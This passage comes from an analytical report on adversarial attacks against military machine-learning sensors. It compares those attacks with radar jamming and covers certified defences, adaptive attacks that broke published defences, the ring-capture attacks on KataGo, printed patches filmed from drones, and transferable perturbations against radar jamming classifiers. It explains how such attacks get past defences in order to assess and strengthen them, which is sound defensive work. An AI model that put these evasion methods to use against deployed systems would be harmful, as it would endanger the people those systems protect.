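For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. An alteration of that length moves the cloud by 1.28 standard deviations, which in the worst case brings the probabilities of A and B both to 0.5.

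This proof doesn't require anyone to know what the network has learned. Like the algebra of monopulse, it rules out a whole class of attacks in advance, but the class is small. A colour patch of 20 by 20 pixels contains 1,200 values, each of which an attacker can change by up to 1, so the total change can have a length of √1200, or about 35. That is more than 50 times the certified radius of 0.64, although the patch covers less than 1 percent of an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Even a change of 4/255 to every value in such an image has a length of about 6.1. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by less than half of one brightness step.

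The defender can increase the radius with more noise, but the classifier has to recognise objects through it. To cover the patch with the same probabilities, σ would have to be about 27 times the full range from black to white, and nothing in the image would remain recognisable. Researchers have also developed certificates for patches, but those hold only for patches up to an assumed maximum size.

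Certification also takes many runs of the classifier, because the defender can only estimate pA from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, he can be 99.9 percent confident that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 with σ = 0.5. Even 100,000 copies with the same label raise the radius only to about 1.9. A drone that has to classify several video frames every second could hardly run its classifier that many times on each one.

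### Testing against an attacker who knows about the repair

Without a proof, the defender has to rely on failed attacks as evidence that the repair holds. An attack may fail because no harmful change exists within the allowed limit, or because the attack method can't find one, and the test result looks the same in both cases.

A defender might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before the classifier receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The fast gradient sign method then leaves the image unchanged, so the defence appears perfect.

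The rounding defence disables only one way of finding the attack. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when he calculates the gradient, because a rounded image is still much like the original. He then raises or lowers each pixel value by 8/255. If the values are spread evenly, about 31 percent of them cross to the next multiple of 0.1, and each of those changes by 0.1. The average change that reaches the classifier is therefore 0.031, the same as without the rounding.

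This is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted by one leading conference that year and found that seven depended on making gradients useless or misleading. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more, although the designers had tried to test their defences with adaptive attacks. Designers may stop looking for attacks too soon because they want their defences to work.

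Researchers responded partly by standardising the test. Most now use AutoAttack, whose four attacks need no manual settings, so designers can't make their defences look better by choosing weak settings. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool behind RobustBench. But the attacks aren't adapted to each defence, so a defence might block all four and still fail against one designed for it. The record of 75.28 percent is therefore an upper limit on how well the network would do against the best possible attacker.

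Other checks are meant to detect signs that a test has gone wrong. Before the main test, *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for testing defences automatically, compares white-box attacks, which use the network's weights, with black-box attacks, which don't. The white-box attacks should do at least as well, so if they do worse, the gradients they rely on are probably misleading. The framework also measures the size of an alteration in three ways: by the largest change to any value, by the Euclidean length used in randomised smoothing, and by the sum of the sizes of all the changes. According to the paper, testing with all three exposes failures that testing with only one would miss.

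Wang and colleagues, whose 2026 attack usually beat defences that clean an image before classifying it, list the adaptive attacks that came before theirs. One from 2018 treated the cleaner as if it left the image unchanged, as in the rounding example, and averaged the gradient over several runs to deal with randomness. It worked against some cleaners but not those that use diffusion models. By 2023 other researchers had designed attacks for diffusion cleaners, using a faster diffusion model to approximate the gradient, and more attacks followed in 2024 and 2025. Defenders kept publishing new diffusion cleaners throughout this period, and the attack by Wang and colleagues worked against several of the recent ones. Defences for language models have also tended to fail once researchers designed attacks specifically against them.

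Some defences work as long as the attacker is missing one fact. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every image before classifying it, in a way that an attacker would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective regardless of what the attacker knew about the model, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20 percent. An attacker who learned the order of the shuffled pixels could compute changes on the shuffled image and then move each change back to its pixel's original place. The shuffling is therefore like a secret radar frequency, which protects the radar only until the enemy finds it.

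### A Go program that people understood and still could not repair

The defences so far failed on networks whose errors people couldn't explain. A clear explanation of the errors might make a lasting repair possible, and the board game Go has provided a test of this idea.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program when researchers first attacked it, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then tries possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

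*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to expect defence to be easier in Go than in image recognition. KataGo plays far better than any human, an attacker can choose only from a limited set of legal moves, and the game has no inherent trade-off between playing well and resisting attack.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one that beat the image cleaners, began the attacks in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an attacking program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The program could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

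The attacker's first trick exploited the rule that the game ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, a few enemy stones left inside an area prevent it from counting as territory. The attacker left such stones behind, KataGo passed without removing them, and the attacker then passed and won on points. This worked in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search.

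The researchers repaired this with a rule that forbids KataGo to pass until passing can no longer affect the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. With 2,048 visits per move, the repaired program won 461 of 1,000 games against the unrepaired one, so the rule weakened it only slightly. They could make this repair without changing the network because ordinary code can check exactly when a pass is safe.

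They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures it. It won 95.7 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, which is enough search to play much better than the best humans. Even with ten million visits, KataGo lost 36 of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The attacker played Go poorly, and human amateurs beat it.

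One of the researchers, an expert player, soon learned to exploit this weakness by studying the attacker's games without help from a computer. He then won more than 90 percent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online. According to Tseng and colleagues, novices can also easily learn to defend against the attack.

Wang and colleagues found a part of the network that seemed to be involved. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The network's internal numbers were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Later training on ring positions changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

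That training began in December 2022, when KataGo's developer started 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version, even when that version used only 32 visits per move. After more training against the new versions, though, the attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, contrasts this with the passing trick, which the researchers had been able to fix by hand.

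The program had learned less from the examples than a person would have. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a Go forum discussion, lightvector, who develops KataGo, explained that the network had improved mostly in positions a few moves before the capture. An opponent could still prepare the attack earlier, before the network recognised the danger. lightvector expected the improvement to spread to earlier positions with further training, but thought the version at the time "probably still quite exploitable".

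Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later versions and tried two others. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design had caused the weakness.

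| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on more attack positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
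| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack exploited a different weakness. KataGo gave away two stones and expected to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented the recapture. The other attacks varied the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and can defend against all the variations about equally well, but KataGo's network didn't carry over what it had learned from one to the next.

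The results from the separately trained attacker are the best evidence that the defences did some good. It had never trained against the intermediate versions of KataGo, and its success rate fell from 81 to 4 percent when KataGo searched eight times as many positions. But more search protected KataGo much less from the last attacker in the series, so the 4 percent figure may partly reflect the separately trained attacker's limitations.

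The convolutional design can't be the only cause of KataGo's weakness, because the transformer has it too. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might judge the safety of a group by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect the practice games, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore some kinds of position. They also mention that other researchers found a network combining both designs more robust than a convolutional one, but still vulnerable to some ring positions.

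People could therefore describe the weakness, reproduce it, teach others to avoid it and point to a few channels in the network, but KataGo still lost. "Watch out for rings" is enough for a person, but developers can't write it into the network's weights and can only supply examples and hope the network learns the general idea. A separate rule, like the one for passing, would have to specify when a ring is in danger, which is the judgement the network gets wrong.

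Explanations are still useful. KataGo's developer needed one to choose the training positions, and the resulting repair stopped the original attacker. Radar engineers face a similar problem, since they understand cross-eye jamming but monopulse radars remain exposed to it. But they can use their understanding to calculate what a change to the radar will achieve, whereas KataGo's developer had to train the network and wait for the next attacker.

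The Go attackers also had advantages that an enemy in the field may lack. They could play as many games as they liked against a copy of the program and see its network's response to every position. Even so, the separately trained attacker used less than 5 percent of the computation that had gone into the defended version of KataGo, and the last attacker in the series used 26 percent.

Within the nine rounds, however, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that a Go program might become fully robust if it could train against enough different attacks. They propose developing faster ways to generate those attacks, so that the defender finds more of them before an opponent does.

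## Whether the attack works through a real sensor

Most of the attacks described so far changed the pixel values of a stored image, which an enemy could do only from inside the defender's computers. Zhang and colleagues point out that an enemy with that much access could do more destructive things than fool a classifier, so they assume he can change only what the sensors pick up, using paint, stickers, reflectors or altered transmissions. His pattern must pass through a lens, a microphone or an antenna before it reaches the network. The defender can calculate which patterns his camera is unable to record, even though he may not know which ones would fool his network.

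### Printed patches filmed from a drone

An adversarial patch is a printed or painted coloured pattern designed to make a neural network err when it appears in a picture. To test patches outdoors for their 2022 report, Zhang and colleagues fixed some to a Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They drove the Jeep around a remote property with a few buildings, dense foliage and open desert while a photographer filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet, the limit under American aviation rules.

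The researchers ran the film through three detectors, programs that find and label objects in a picture, each trained on a different collection of aerial or satellite images. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about all three, and they designed one of the patches to work at different sizes. When they added patches digitally to stored images, detection fell to nearly zero in all three programs.

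The printed patches did much less. With the camera at about 100 feet, they could still make a detector report two objects where there was one Jeep. Above that height they stopped working, because the camera no longer recorded their pattern clearly.

Simple geometry explains why the patch fades before the vehicle does. Suppose a camera points straight down and records 1,920 pixels across a field of view of 60 degrees. From a height h it sees a strip of ground 2h·tan 30° wide, so the width of ground in each pixel is

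2h·tan 30° / 1920 ≈ 0.0006h

At 100 feet (about 30 metres), each pixel covers 1.8 centimetres, so a patch one metre wide spans 55 pixels. At 400 feet the same patch spans about 14 pixels, too few to show much detail. But a vehicle four metres long still spans 55 pixels at that height, so a detector can recognise its shape.

Zhang and colleagues expect that an enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields to fool surveillance aircraft at operational distances, which rules them out for moving vehicles. The size needed also depends on the lens. A lens that shows a distant vehicle in fine detail would also show the patch on its roof. The defender gains most from a detector that can recognise a vehicle from very few pixels, because a small patch then never appears in enough detail to work. The researchers recommend building one, or running several detectors on the same video at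 different sizes and comparing the results. They think a patch is extremely unlikely to fool a detector at every size.

The trial doesn't show how much of the protection came from the camera, because the scene and the vehicle also differed from those in the digital test. The digital test used images from the detectors' training datasets. The drone film showed a Jeep, which none of the detectors had a category for, in a desert, which two of them had not been trained on. One detector often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. Adding the same patches digitally to the drone film would have separated the camera's effect from these other differences. The 100-foot limit was also measured with one camera, one set of patches and detectors whose designs were already several years old, so it is a historical result rather than a safe height.

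An attacker can also prepare for the physics by simulating many distances, angles and lighting conditions and looking for a pattern that works on average across them. Zhang and colleagues mention that other researchers had already printed a plastic turtle in 2018 that a program classified as a rifle. Both sides can use optics to work out what an attack has to survive. The defender's remaining advantage is that he chooses where the camera goes, while the attacker has to guess its position.

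### One glimpse every 3.3 seconds

Even a very good patch would fail in some frames of a video. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch that works 99 percent of the time would still reveal a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds, which they consider often enough for a good program to track it. If p is the chance that the patch fails in a given frame and f the number of frames per second, the average wait for a glimpse is

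1 / (pf) = 1 / (0.01 × 30) ≈ 3.3 seconds

The 99 percent figure is an assumption that favours the attacker, not a measurement. The calculation also assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated, as a note in the report acknowledges. This is unlikely for successive frames. In the thirtieth of a second between them, a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second moves only half a metre, and the drone's height and viewing angle hardly change, so the network receives almost the same picture again and will often make the same mistake.

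Suppose instead that each success or failure of the patch lasts for a certain time, and that the patch still fails in one period out of every hundred. The vehicle is still detected in 1 percent of frames, but it stays hidden for much longer between detections.

| How long each success or failure lasts | Average wait for a glimpse | Chance of staying hidden for a minute |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 3.3 seconds | About 1 in 70 million |
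| One second | 100 seconds | 55% |
| Ten seconds | 17 minutes | 94% |

Real errors would follow a less regular pattern. Vibration, electronic noise and video compression vary from frame to frame and may tip a borderline case either way. But the drone trial gives a reason to expect long runs of the same result, because the patches' effect depended strongly on the drone's height, which changes over seconds rather than frames. A drone that stays low might miss the vehicle throughout its pass, while one that stays above 100 feet would detect it nearly all the time, so an average of 99 percent would describe neither flight. The researchers could check this on their own film by counting how often a detector misses the Jeep in the frame after a miss.

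A longer failure of the patch also makes it easier for the defender to track the vehicle. Thirty detections in a row make a much more convincing track than a single one, especially if the detector also reports a vehicle in one of every hundred empty frames. If the detections were isolated and 3.3 seconds apart, the vehicle would move 50 metres between them. A program could follow it along an empty desert road, but might confuse it with other vehicles in traffic.

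### Why cruder means often work better

The speech experiment by Zhang and colleagues is the clearest support for their view that an enemy often has options that take fewer resources and work better than a calculated attack. Their crafted alteration reduced the speaker-recognition program's accuracy by 12 percentage points, while a lower sampling rate reduced it by 50. Not every crude change did more damage than the crafted one, since making the recording quieter reduced accuracy by only 7 points.

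The researchers could make these changes directly to the audio files, but a real speaker has to send his altered voice over a radio link. When the researchers played crafted clips into a microphone and transmitted them by radio, noise from the recording and the surroundings made the attack ineffective. But unaltered clips also arrived with too much static for the transcription program to work, so the defender had no transcript either way.

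The effect of a lower sampling rate survives transmission because lowering the rate removes information instead of adding a delicate pattern. A recording with f samples per second can preserve only frequencies up to f/2, so halving the rate from 16,000 to 8,000 samples per second lowers the limit from 8 to 4 kilohertz. Later noise cannot restore the lost frequencies, but a listener can still understand the speech, as on an ordinary telephone call.

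Because engineers know which frequencies are missing, they can propose a repair. Zhang and colleagues suggest converting every recording to the lowest expected sampling rate and training the program on those. The program would then never rely on frequencies that an enemy might remove, although it might recognise fewer people under good conditions. This resembles how engineers repair radars, even though the program that failed was a neural network.

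Crude changes are also easier to notice. When the researchers compared the clips statistically, the quiet, noisy and low-rate ones formed separate groups, while the crafted ones were much harder to tell from normal speech. A defender with a large collection of ordinary recordings could use these differences to detect tampering. The crafted attack would therefore be more useful to an enemy who could make it work over the air.

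Even in 2022 there were signs that this might become possible. Zhang and colleagues describe FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker recognition that needed only the target program's outputs. It succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time over the air and 34 to 68 percent of the time when transferred to other programs. They wrote that such attacks could be approaching military usefulness, but cautioned that researchers typically tested them in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. The comparison between crafted and crude attacks on speech may therefore have changed since their experiment.

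The case for crude methods holds up better when the same action can deceive both a person and a program, as when false objects appear in a radar picture. An enemy who can insert such objects gains little by adding a disturbance that affects only a network. A person checking the picture would catch an attack that fools only the network, but might miss the false objects.

The conclusion covers only attempts to hide something. Zhang and colleagues left out decoys, which make a program report targets that don't exist. A decoy can be useful even if it works from only a few angles, because each false report takes up an analyst's time. But decoys also give the defender examples for retraining, whereas the defender may never notice a vehicle that the detector missed.

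### Combining sensors

A printed patch that fools a camera has no effect on a radar or on a receiver listening for the vehicle's radio. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend combining different kinds of sensors, but warn that a simple majority vote may not be enough. Suppose, for example, that three sensors each miss 20 percent of vehicles and that their errors are independent. A majority vote then misses about 10 percent of vehicles. If a patch makes the camera miss 99 percent of them, the vote misses about 36 percent.

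| Rule for reporting a vehicle | Missed without a patch | Missed with a patch | False reports in empty places |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera alone | 20% | 99% | 5% |
| At least two of three sensors | 10% | 36% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three sensors | 0.8% | 4% | 14% |

The vote prevents the patch from hiding most vehicles, but the share of vehicles missed still more than triples. Accepting a report from any one sensor nearly solves that problem but produces many more false reports, which an enemy could increase with decoys.

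Sensors can also fail together when no one is attacking them. Zhang and colleagues discuss a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars struck and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a street at night. The car carried a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Two of the three systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would also have failed. A situation that is unusual for one sensor's program can also be unusual for another's, particularly if both programs learned from similar examples.

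The worst fault was in the ordinary software that combined the results. In the last 5.6 seconds, the label for the woman changed at least six times, and the software threw away her earlier positions each time, so it never had a long enough track to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the program to keep those positions, and the American accident investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision. Engineers could make this repair without finding out why the labels kept changing.

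Zhang and colleagues use the case to argue that the defender's software should keep a list of objects and their movements, and match each new detection to the list by position, regardless of its label. This would help against patches that work only some of the time, because a few correct detections from different sensors could be enough to keep tracking an object. It can't help if the enemy blinds every sensor, but the enemy would need several different methods to work at the same time.

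### Radars that contain neural networks

Some recent radars and research designs use a neural network to identify how an enemy is jamming them. The receiver turns the incoming wave into a series of samples, each a pair of numbers giving the wave's strength and phase. Different kinds of jamming leave different traces in the samples. Noise jamming, for example, fills a band of frequencies, while deception jamming contains delayed copies of the radar's own pulse. The network learns from many signals that engineers have labelled, and it gives each type of jamming a score. The radar's control program can then choose a countermeasure for the highest-scoring type.

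Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) attacked networks of this kind in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*. The researchers, all from China's National University of Defense Technology, simulated ten types of jamming because real recordings are secret. They trained four convolutional networks, three recurrent networks (which read a signal in order and keep a running summary) and two transformers (which can compare distant parts of a signal directly). On a test set of 1,000 signals, all nine networks were more than 98 percent accurate, and six made no mistakes.

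The researchers then added small changes to the jamming signals, limited to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is 2.5 percent of the full range, comparable to about 6/255 for a pixel value. They computed the changes on one network and tried them on the other eight, for 72 pairs in all. On average, 67 percent of the altered signals fooled a network that the attacker hadn't used, compared with 57 percent for the best earlier method. The average ranged from 50 to 80 percent depending on the surrogate. Transfer between families also varied:

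| Attack computed on | Success on convolutional networks | Success on recurrent networks | Success on transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | – | 76.9% | 52.7% |
| Recurrent networks | 60.1% | – | 42.6% |
| Transformers | 66.5% | 71.2% | – |

Using a transformer would apparently help a defender, but not enough to rely on. But the figures may be high for other reasons. All nine networks dealt with the same ten types from the same simulation, whereas an enemy would have to guess what signals the real radar had learned from. Xing and colleagues also counted any wrong label as a success and didn't report the effect of random changes of the same size. Random damage can't explain the whole result, because older methods with the same limit succeeded only 30 to 57 percent of the time.

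The attack was less effective against some types of jamming. When it altered sweeping noise or jamming concentrated at several separate frequencies, the networks' internal values changed only slightly. The researchers think these types leave such distinctive traces that a small addition can't disguise them. If so, a radar designer could use the physics of a signal to judge which labels to trust most, even without understanding the network.

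They also compared the surrogate's gradients with the target's while computing the attacks. With the older method, the surrogate's gradients were closer to the target's almost throughout, but the attacks fooled the target less often. When attacks were transferred from one convolutional network to another, for instance, the older method succeeded 78 percent of the time and the new method 96 percent. A defender therefore can't judge the risk of transfer just by checking whether two networks have similar gradients.

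### Passing through the matched filter

Before the altered signal can do its work, it must still function as jamming. Many radars use a matched filter, which compares the incoming signal x with a stored copy s of the transmitted pulse at every possible delay n:

y[n] = Σ x[k] · s*[k − n], summed over all samples k

The star means that the filter reverses the phase of the copy. When an echo lines up with the copy, all the terms add together and produce a sharp peak. The pulse in the simulation lasted 20 microseconds, which corresponds to three kilometres of range, and swept through 10 megahertz. The filter compresses the pulse to about a tenth of a microsecond, or 15 metres. If a disturbance doesn't resemble the pulse, the filter spreads it thinly over the background instead of producing a peak.

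In an example with several false targets, Xing and colleagues report that the disturbance weakened the highest false echo by 0.000 decibels. Even a small random addition would normally shift the peak by about a hundredth of a decibel, so they may have scaled both outputs to the same height before comparing them, which would always give a loss of zero. Either way, the loss should be too small to matter to a jammer.

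The background rose by 5.8 decibels, a factor of nearly four. The researchers call this tolerable for a receiver that adjusts its threshold to the noise, but they don't simulate one. If the threshold rose by the same factor, the weakest false echoes would fall below it, along with the weakest true ones. In a real radar, other noise might hide much of the rise. A defender could test whether the rise is large enough to warn of an attack.

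The filter doesn't protect the network, because the network reads the signal before the filter compresses it. An engineer could place the network after the filter, where the disturbance would be much weaker relative to the false echo. This might help, but the filter is a known calculation, and an attacker could include it when computing the disturbance. The history of defences that clean images before classifying them suggests testing this arrangement against an attacker who knows about it.

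Xing and colleagues included some physical distortions in their calculations by averaging over random delays, noise and phase shifts. They then tested the resulting signals under similar conditions. Their attack worked in every case as they varied the delay and phase, while the success rate of older attacks fell to about 72 percent at some settings. But all 256 signals in this test already fooled the network before any distortion, and the attacker had that network's weights. The result shows that the attack can survive distortions its designer anticipated, but not how many attacks would fool an unknown radar after travelling through the air.

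The team says the simulation leaves out several effects, including the Doppler spread from fast-moving aircraft and reflections from complex terrain, and the method has not yet been tried on radio hardware. The method is also too slow to run live, since computing one altered signal took 0.8 seconds on average and an echo from 150 kilometres away returns in a thousandth of a second. A jammer would have to prepare its signals in advance or use a much faster method. Varying the radar's pulse unpredictably, a standard defence against deception, could also make this attack harder, because a disturbance prepared for the old pulse might no longer fit.

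A radar with such a network can fail in two ways at once, because the false echo exploits the way the radar measures range and the added disturbance exploits what the network has learned about jamming. Suppose the network mistakes false echoes for noise and the control program responds by changing frequency. The jammer copies the next pulse at its new frequency, so the false echoes continue. Xing and colleagues didn't simulate this response, and the harm depends on how much the radar relies on the network. Engineers can limit the harm by keeping older checks in place. A radar that always checks whether a target's range and Doppler shift agree can still reject a false echo that the network has mislabelled, unless the jammer has made the two match.

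### Evidence from the battlefield and the test range

Commanders have used chaff and jammers in war for decades, but calculated attacks on neural networks have no comparable public record. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, runs a programme on such attacks, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The programme's summary, *SABER*, says that they "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". It adds that researchers usually test them in simulations or in physical surroundings much tidier than a battlefield, so the risk to military systems remains largely unknown.

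This lack of evidence is consistent with either a small danger or an undetected one. If a patch hides a vehicle, the operator sees an empty road and has nothing to report. If he later learns that the vehicle was there, he may blame bad weather or an ordinary detector error. Armed forces also have reasons to keep their attacks and failures secret. Proposals for deceiving enemy AI, such as Chuck de Caro's idea of polluting the data behind Chinese models, show only that people have considered such attacks.

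SABER is meant to replace some of this guesswork with field tests. It will assemble a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years. According to DARPA, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says nobody yet has a well-developed way to assess the AI systems already on the battlefield. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he also criticised earlier work for focusing on the model and neglecting the equipment around it.

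A DARPA (2025) presentation for potential contractors listed eight points where an enemy might interfere. Some are in front of the sensor, where an enemy could place a patch or change the surroundings in a way that corrupts future training data. Others include the sensor, the link that carries its data, the database and the model. The tests could therefore show whether an enemy who can't get a pattern through the lens could attack more easily at a later point. Including so many points also makes the results harder to compare with those of the 2022 drone trial, which allowed only physical changes to the scene.

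The planned exercises address several weaknesses of laboratory experiments. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each will last at least seven days, and the red team must consider effects on more than one sensor. The organisers will vary how much the team knows about its target, from white-box access to a "hidden-box" condition beyond the usual black box. They will measure how much computing power an attack requires and experiment with how easy it is to notice. They also intend to judge the red team by how it affects the decisions of the person supervising the vehicle, since a network's error does little harm if that person corrects it.

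SIGNAL Media describes a schedule of about two years. After four months of planning, the team would hold four exercises with ground vehicles over nine months, using each to improve its methods, and then repeat the series with drones. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported in February 2026 that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract for the project. The contract shows that the military takes the possibility seriously enough to pay for tests, but it gives no information about their results.

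Ordinary field tests of military AI don't measure whether a calculated attack works through a real sensor. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes US Army software that helps soldiers find targets in drone images. The Army has tried it with an operational unit and plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. It trains the software on images from varied environments so that it can find hidden or camouflaged targets. The article gives no success rates and doesn't mention calculated attacks. The digital results from 2022 suggest that such software could pass a test with nets and foliage and still fail against a pattern designed for its network.

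SABER's exercises could supply the missing comparison, but outsiders may not see it. The programme operates at the Secret level, participants need security clearances, and DARPA must approve anything they publish. If no account of a successful attack appears, the public won't know whether the vehicles resisted the red team or the results stayed secret.

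## Judging whether the contest can be managed

Radar engineers never made a sensor that nobody could deceive, and planners can't reasonably demand one from machine learning. Planners can call a contest manageable if they notice deceptions, predict roughly what the enemy will try next, limit the damage, repair the sensor in time, and know before combat that the repair works. The table applies these tests to a radar and to a neural network that identifies objects.

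| Test | Radar | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the deception | Usually easy with strong noise, which shows on the display; harder with false echoes, which can look like an ordinary track | Hard when the enemy hides something, because the operator receives no report to doubt |
| Predicting the next attack | Fairly good, because a signal has few properties to alter and engineers know what each repair assumes | Poor, because nobody can list the patterns that a large network has learned |
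| Bounding the worst case | Good for a known technique, because engineers can calculate its effect from the enemy's power and distance | Good only for small changes, because proofs for large networks rarely cover anything bigger |
| Repairing in time | Quick if new tactics or software will do; slow if the radar needs new parts | Quick once the defender has examples of the attack, because retraining needs no new parts |
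| Knowing before combat that the repair works | Fairly good, because engineers can calculate and measure the effect, though the enemy may keep some signals in reserve | Poor, because a failed attack may only mean that the tester missed a better one |

A good result on one test can make up for a bad result on another. A defender who can't predict the next attack may still cope if he notices it at once and repairs the damage within days. But being able to repair damage quickly doesn't help him if he never notices the attack.

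### Why machine learning looks harder to manage

In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, people have time to look at only a small percentage of the incoming data, and they review the targets that the program reports, so they never see a vehicle it misses. Suppose they also check a random share s of all pictures, and the enemy hides a vehicle in n pictures a day. They will come across the first of these after an average of 1/(sn) days. If they check 1 percent, the average wait is 100 days when the enemy hides a vehicle in one picture a day, and five days when it does so in 20. An enemy who saves the attack for a few important movements could keep it secret for a long time.

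Statistical alarms might shorten the wait, but Neal Ziring, technical director of the US National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Directorate, told a webinar that research on detecting attacks was "far less mature" than research on making them. The remark appears in an article on the website of CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Lohn's primer.

Attacks are hard to predict because so many are possible. A bench test of a radar's frequencies takes thousands of readings, but a patch of 20 by 20 pixels in only two colours allows 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, or more than 10¹²⁰. A defender can't tell which of these are dangerous without running the network. Even in Go, where people could describe the weakness in a sentence, retrained programs kept losing to variations of the same attack.

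CSET's *Pentagon, Rivals to Play Cat and Mouse Game with AI* warns of an "interminable battle" over military AI. Electronic warfare has also gone on for decades, but its engineers can tell a commander more between rounds. A radar engineer can say that frequency hopping will extend the burn-through range tenfold against a given jammer, whereas a neural network's engineer can usually report only that the best attacks the team tried have failed. Many published defences had passed such tests before someone broke them.

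A shared base model adds to the problem. A commander can withdraw a defeated sensor and rely on others in the meantime, but if they all use the same base model, the others may have the same weakness.

### How quickly a defender can respond

Machine learning does best on speed of repair. Zhang and colleagues expect a military to need days to weeks to devise a countermeasure to an attack on an AI system, hours to install new software, and weeks to train people in any new procedures. A radar that needs a new antenna or receiver could take much longer. Even simple equipment was slow to arrive in wartime. Webster and Frankland (1961), in the British official history *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, report that in April 1943 officials expected to wait another eighteen months for a machine to throw metal strips out of bombers.

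But those estimates cover only the time after the defender has noticed the attack. Zhang and colleagues call the time needed to notice it "highly variable" and say that it depends on luck, the frequency of spot checks, or statistical alerts. If noticing the attack takes 100 days, as in the example above, devising a repair takes two weeks and installing it takes half a day, the enemy can use the attack for about 115 days. Installing the software in one hour would shorten that by less than half a day, while checking twice as many pictures would shorten it by 50 days. The estimate of hours also covers only the installation. Searching for new attacks on a repaired network can take far more computation than the repair, as it did in Go, so a commander who wants the software within hours may have to accept it largely untested.

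Radar repairs don't always need new hardware either. USAF Test Pilot School's *Electronic Combat Systems* (1989), which reprints a 1987 US Air Force pamphlet, describes computer-based equipment that the Air Force began to develop in the early 1970s, starting with a receiver that warns a crew when a radar is tracking their aircraft. Engineers could change its software, but they needed to know what to change. The Soviet Union had introduced more than 25 new fire-control systems since 1970 and altered most of the older ones. The Air Staff rejected the first request for an organisation to support the new equipment because nobody had arranged for the intelligence it would need. The database of enemy signals didn't begin operating until 1978.

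That system now has trouble keeping up. RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* concludes that identifying, tracking and responding to new threats requires much faster updates than the Air Force designed its process for. Machine learning's speed advantage is therefore clearest over older radars. For modern radars and machine learning systems alike, the slowest step may be finding out what the enemy has done.

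### What the attacker cannot be sure of

Opacity also hinders the attacker. An enemy who wants to drive a missile launcher past a drone may have tested a camouflage pattern only on his own networks. If losing the launcher would hurt him ten times as much as getting it past the drone would help him, he needs to be at least 10/11, or about 91 percent, sure of success. He can hardly be that sure of a pattern he has never tried on the drone's network.

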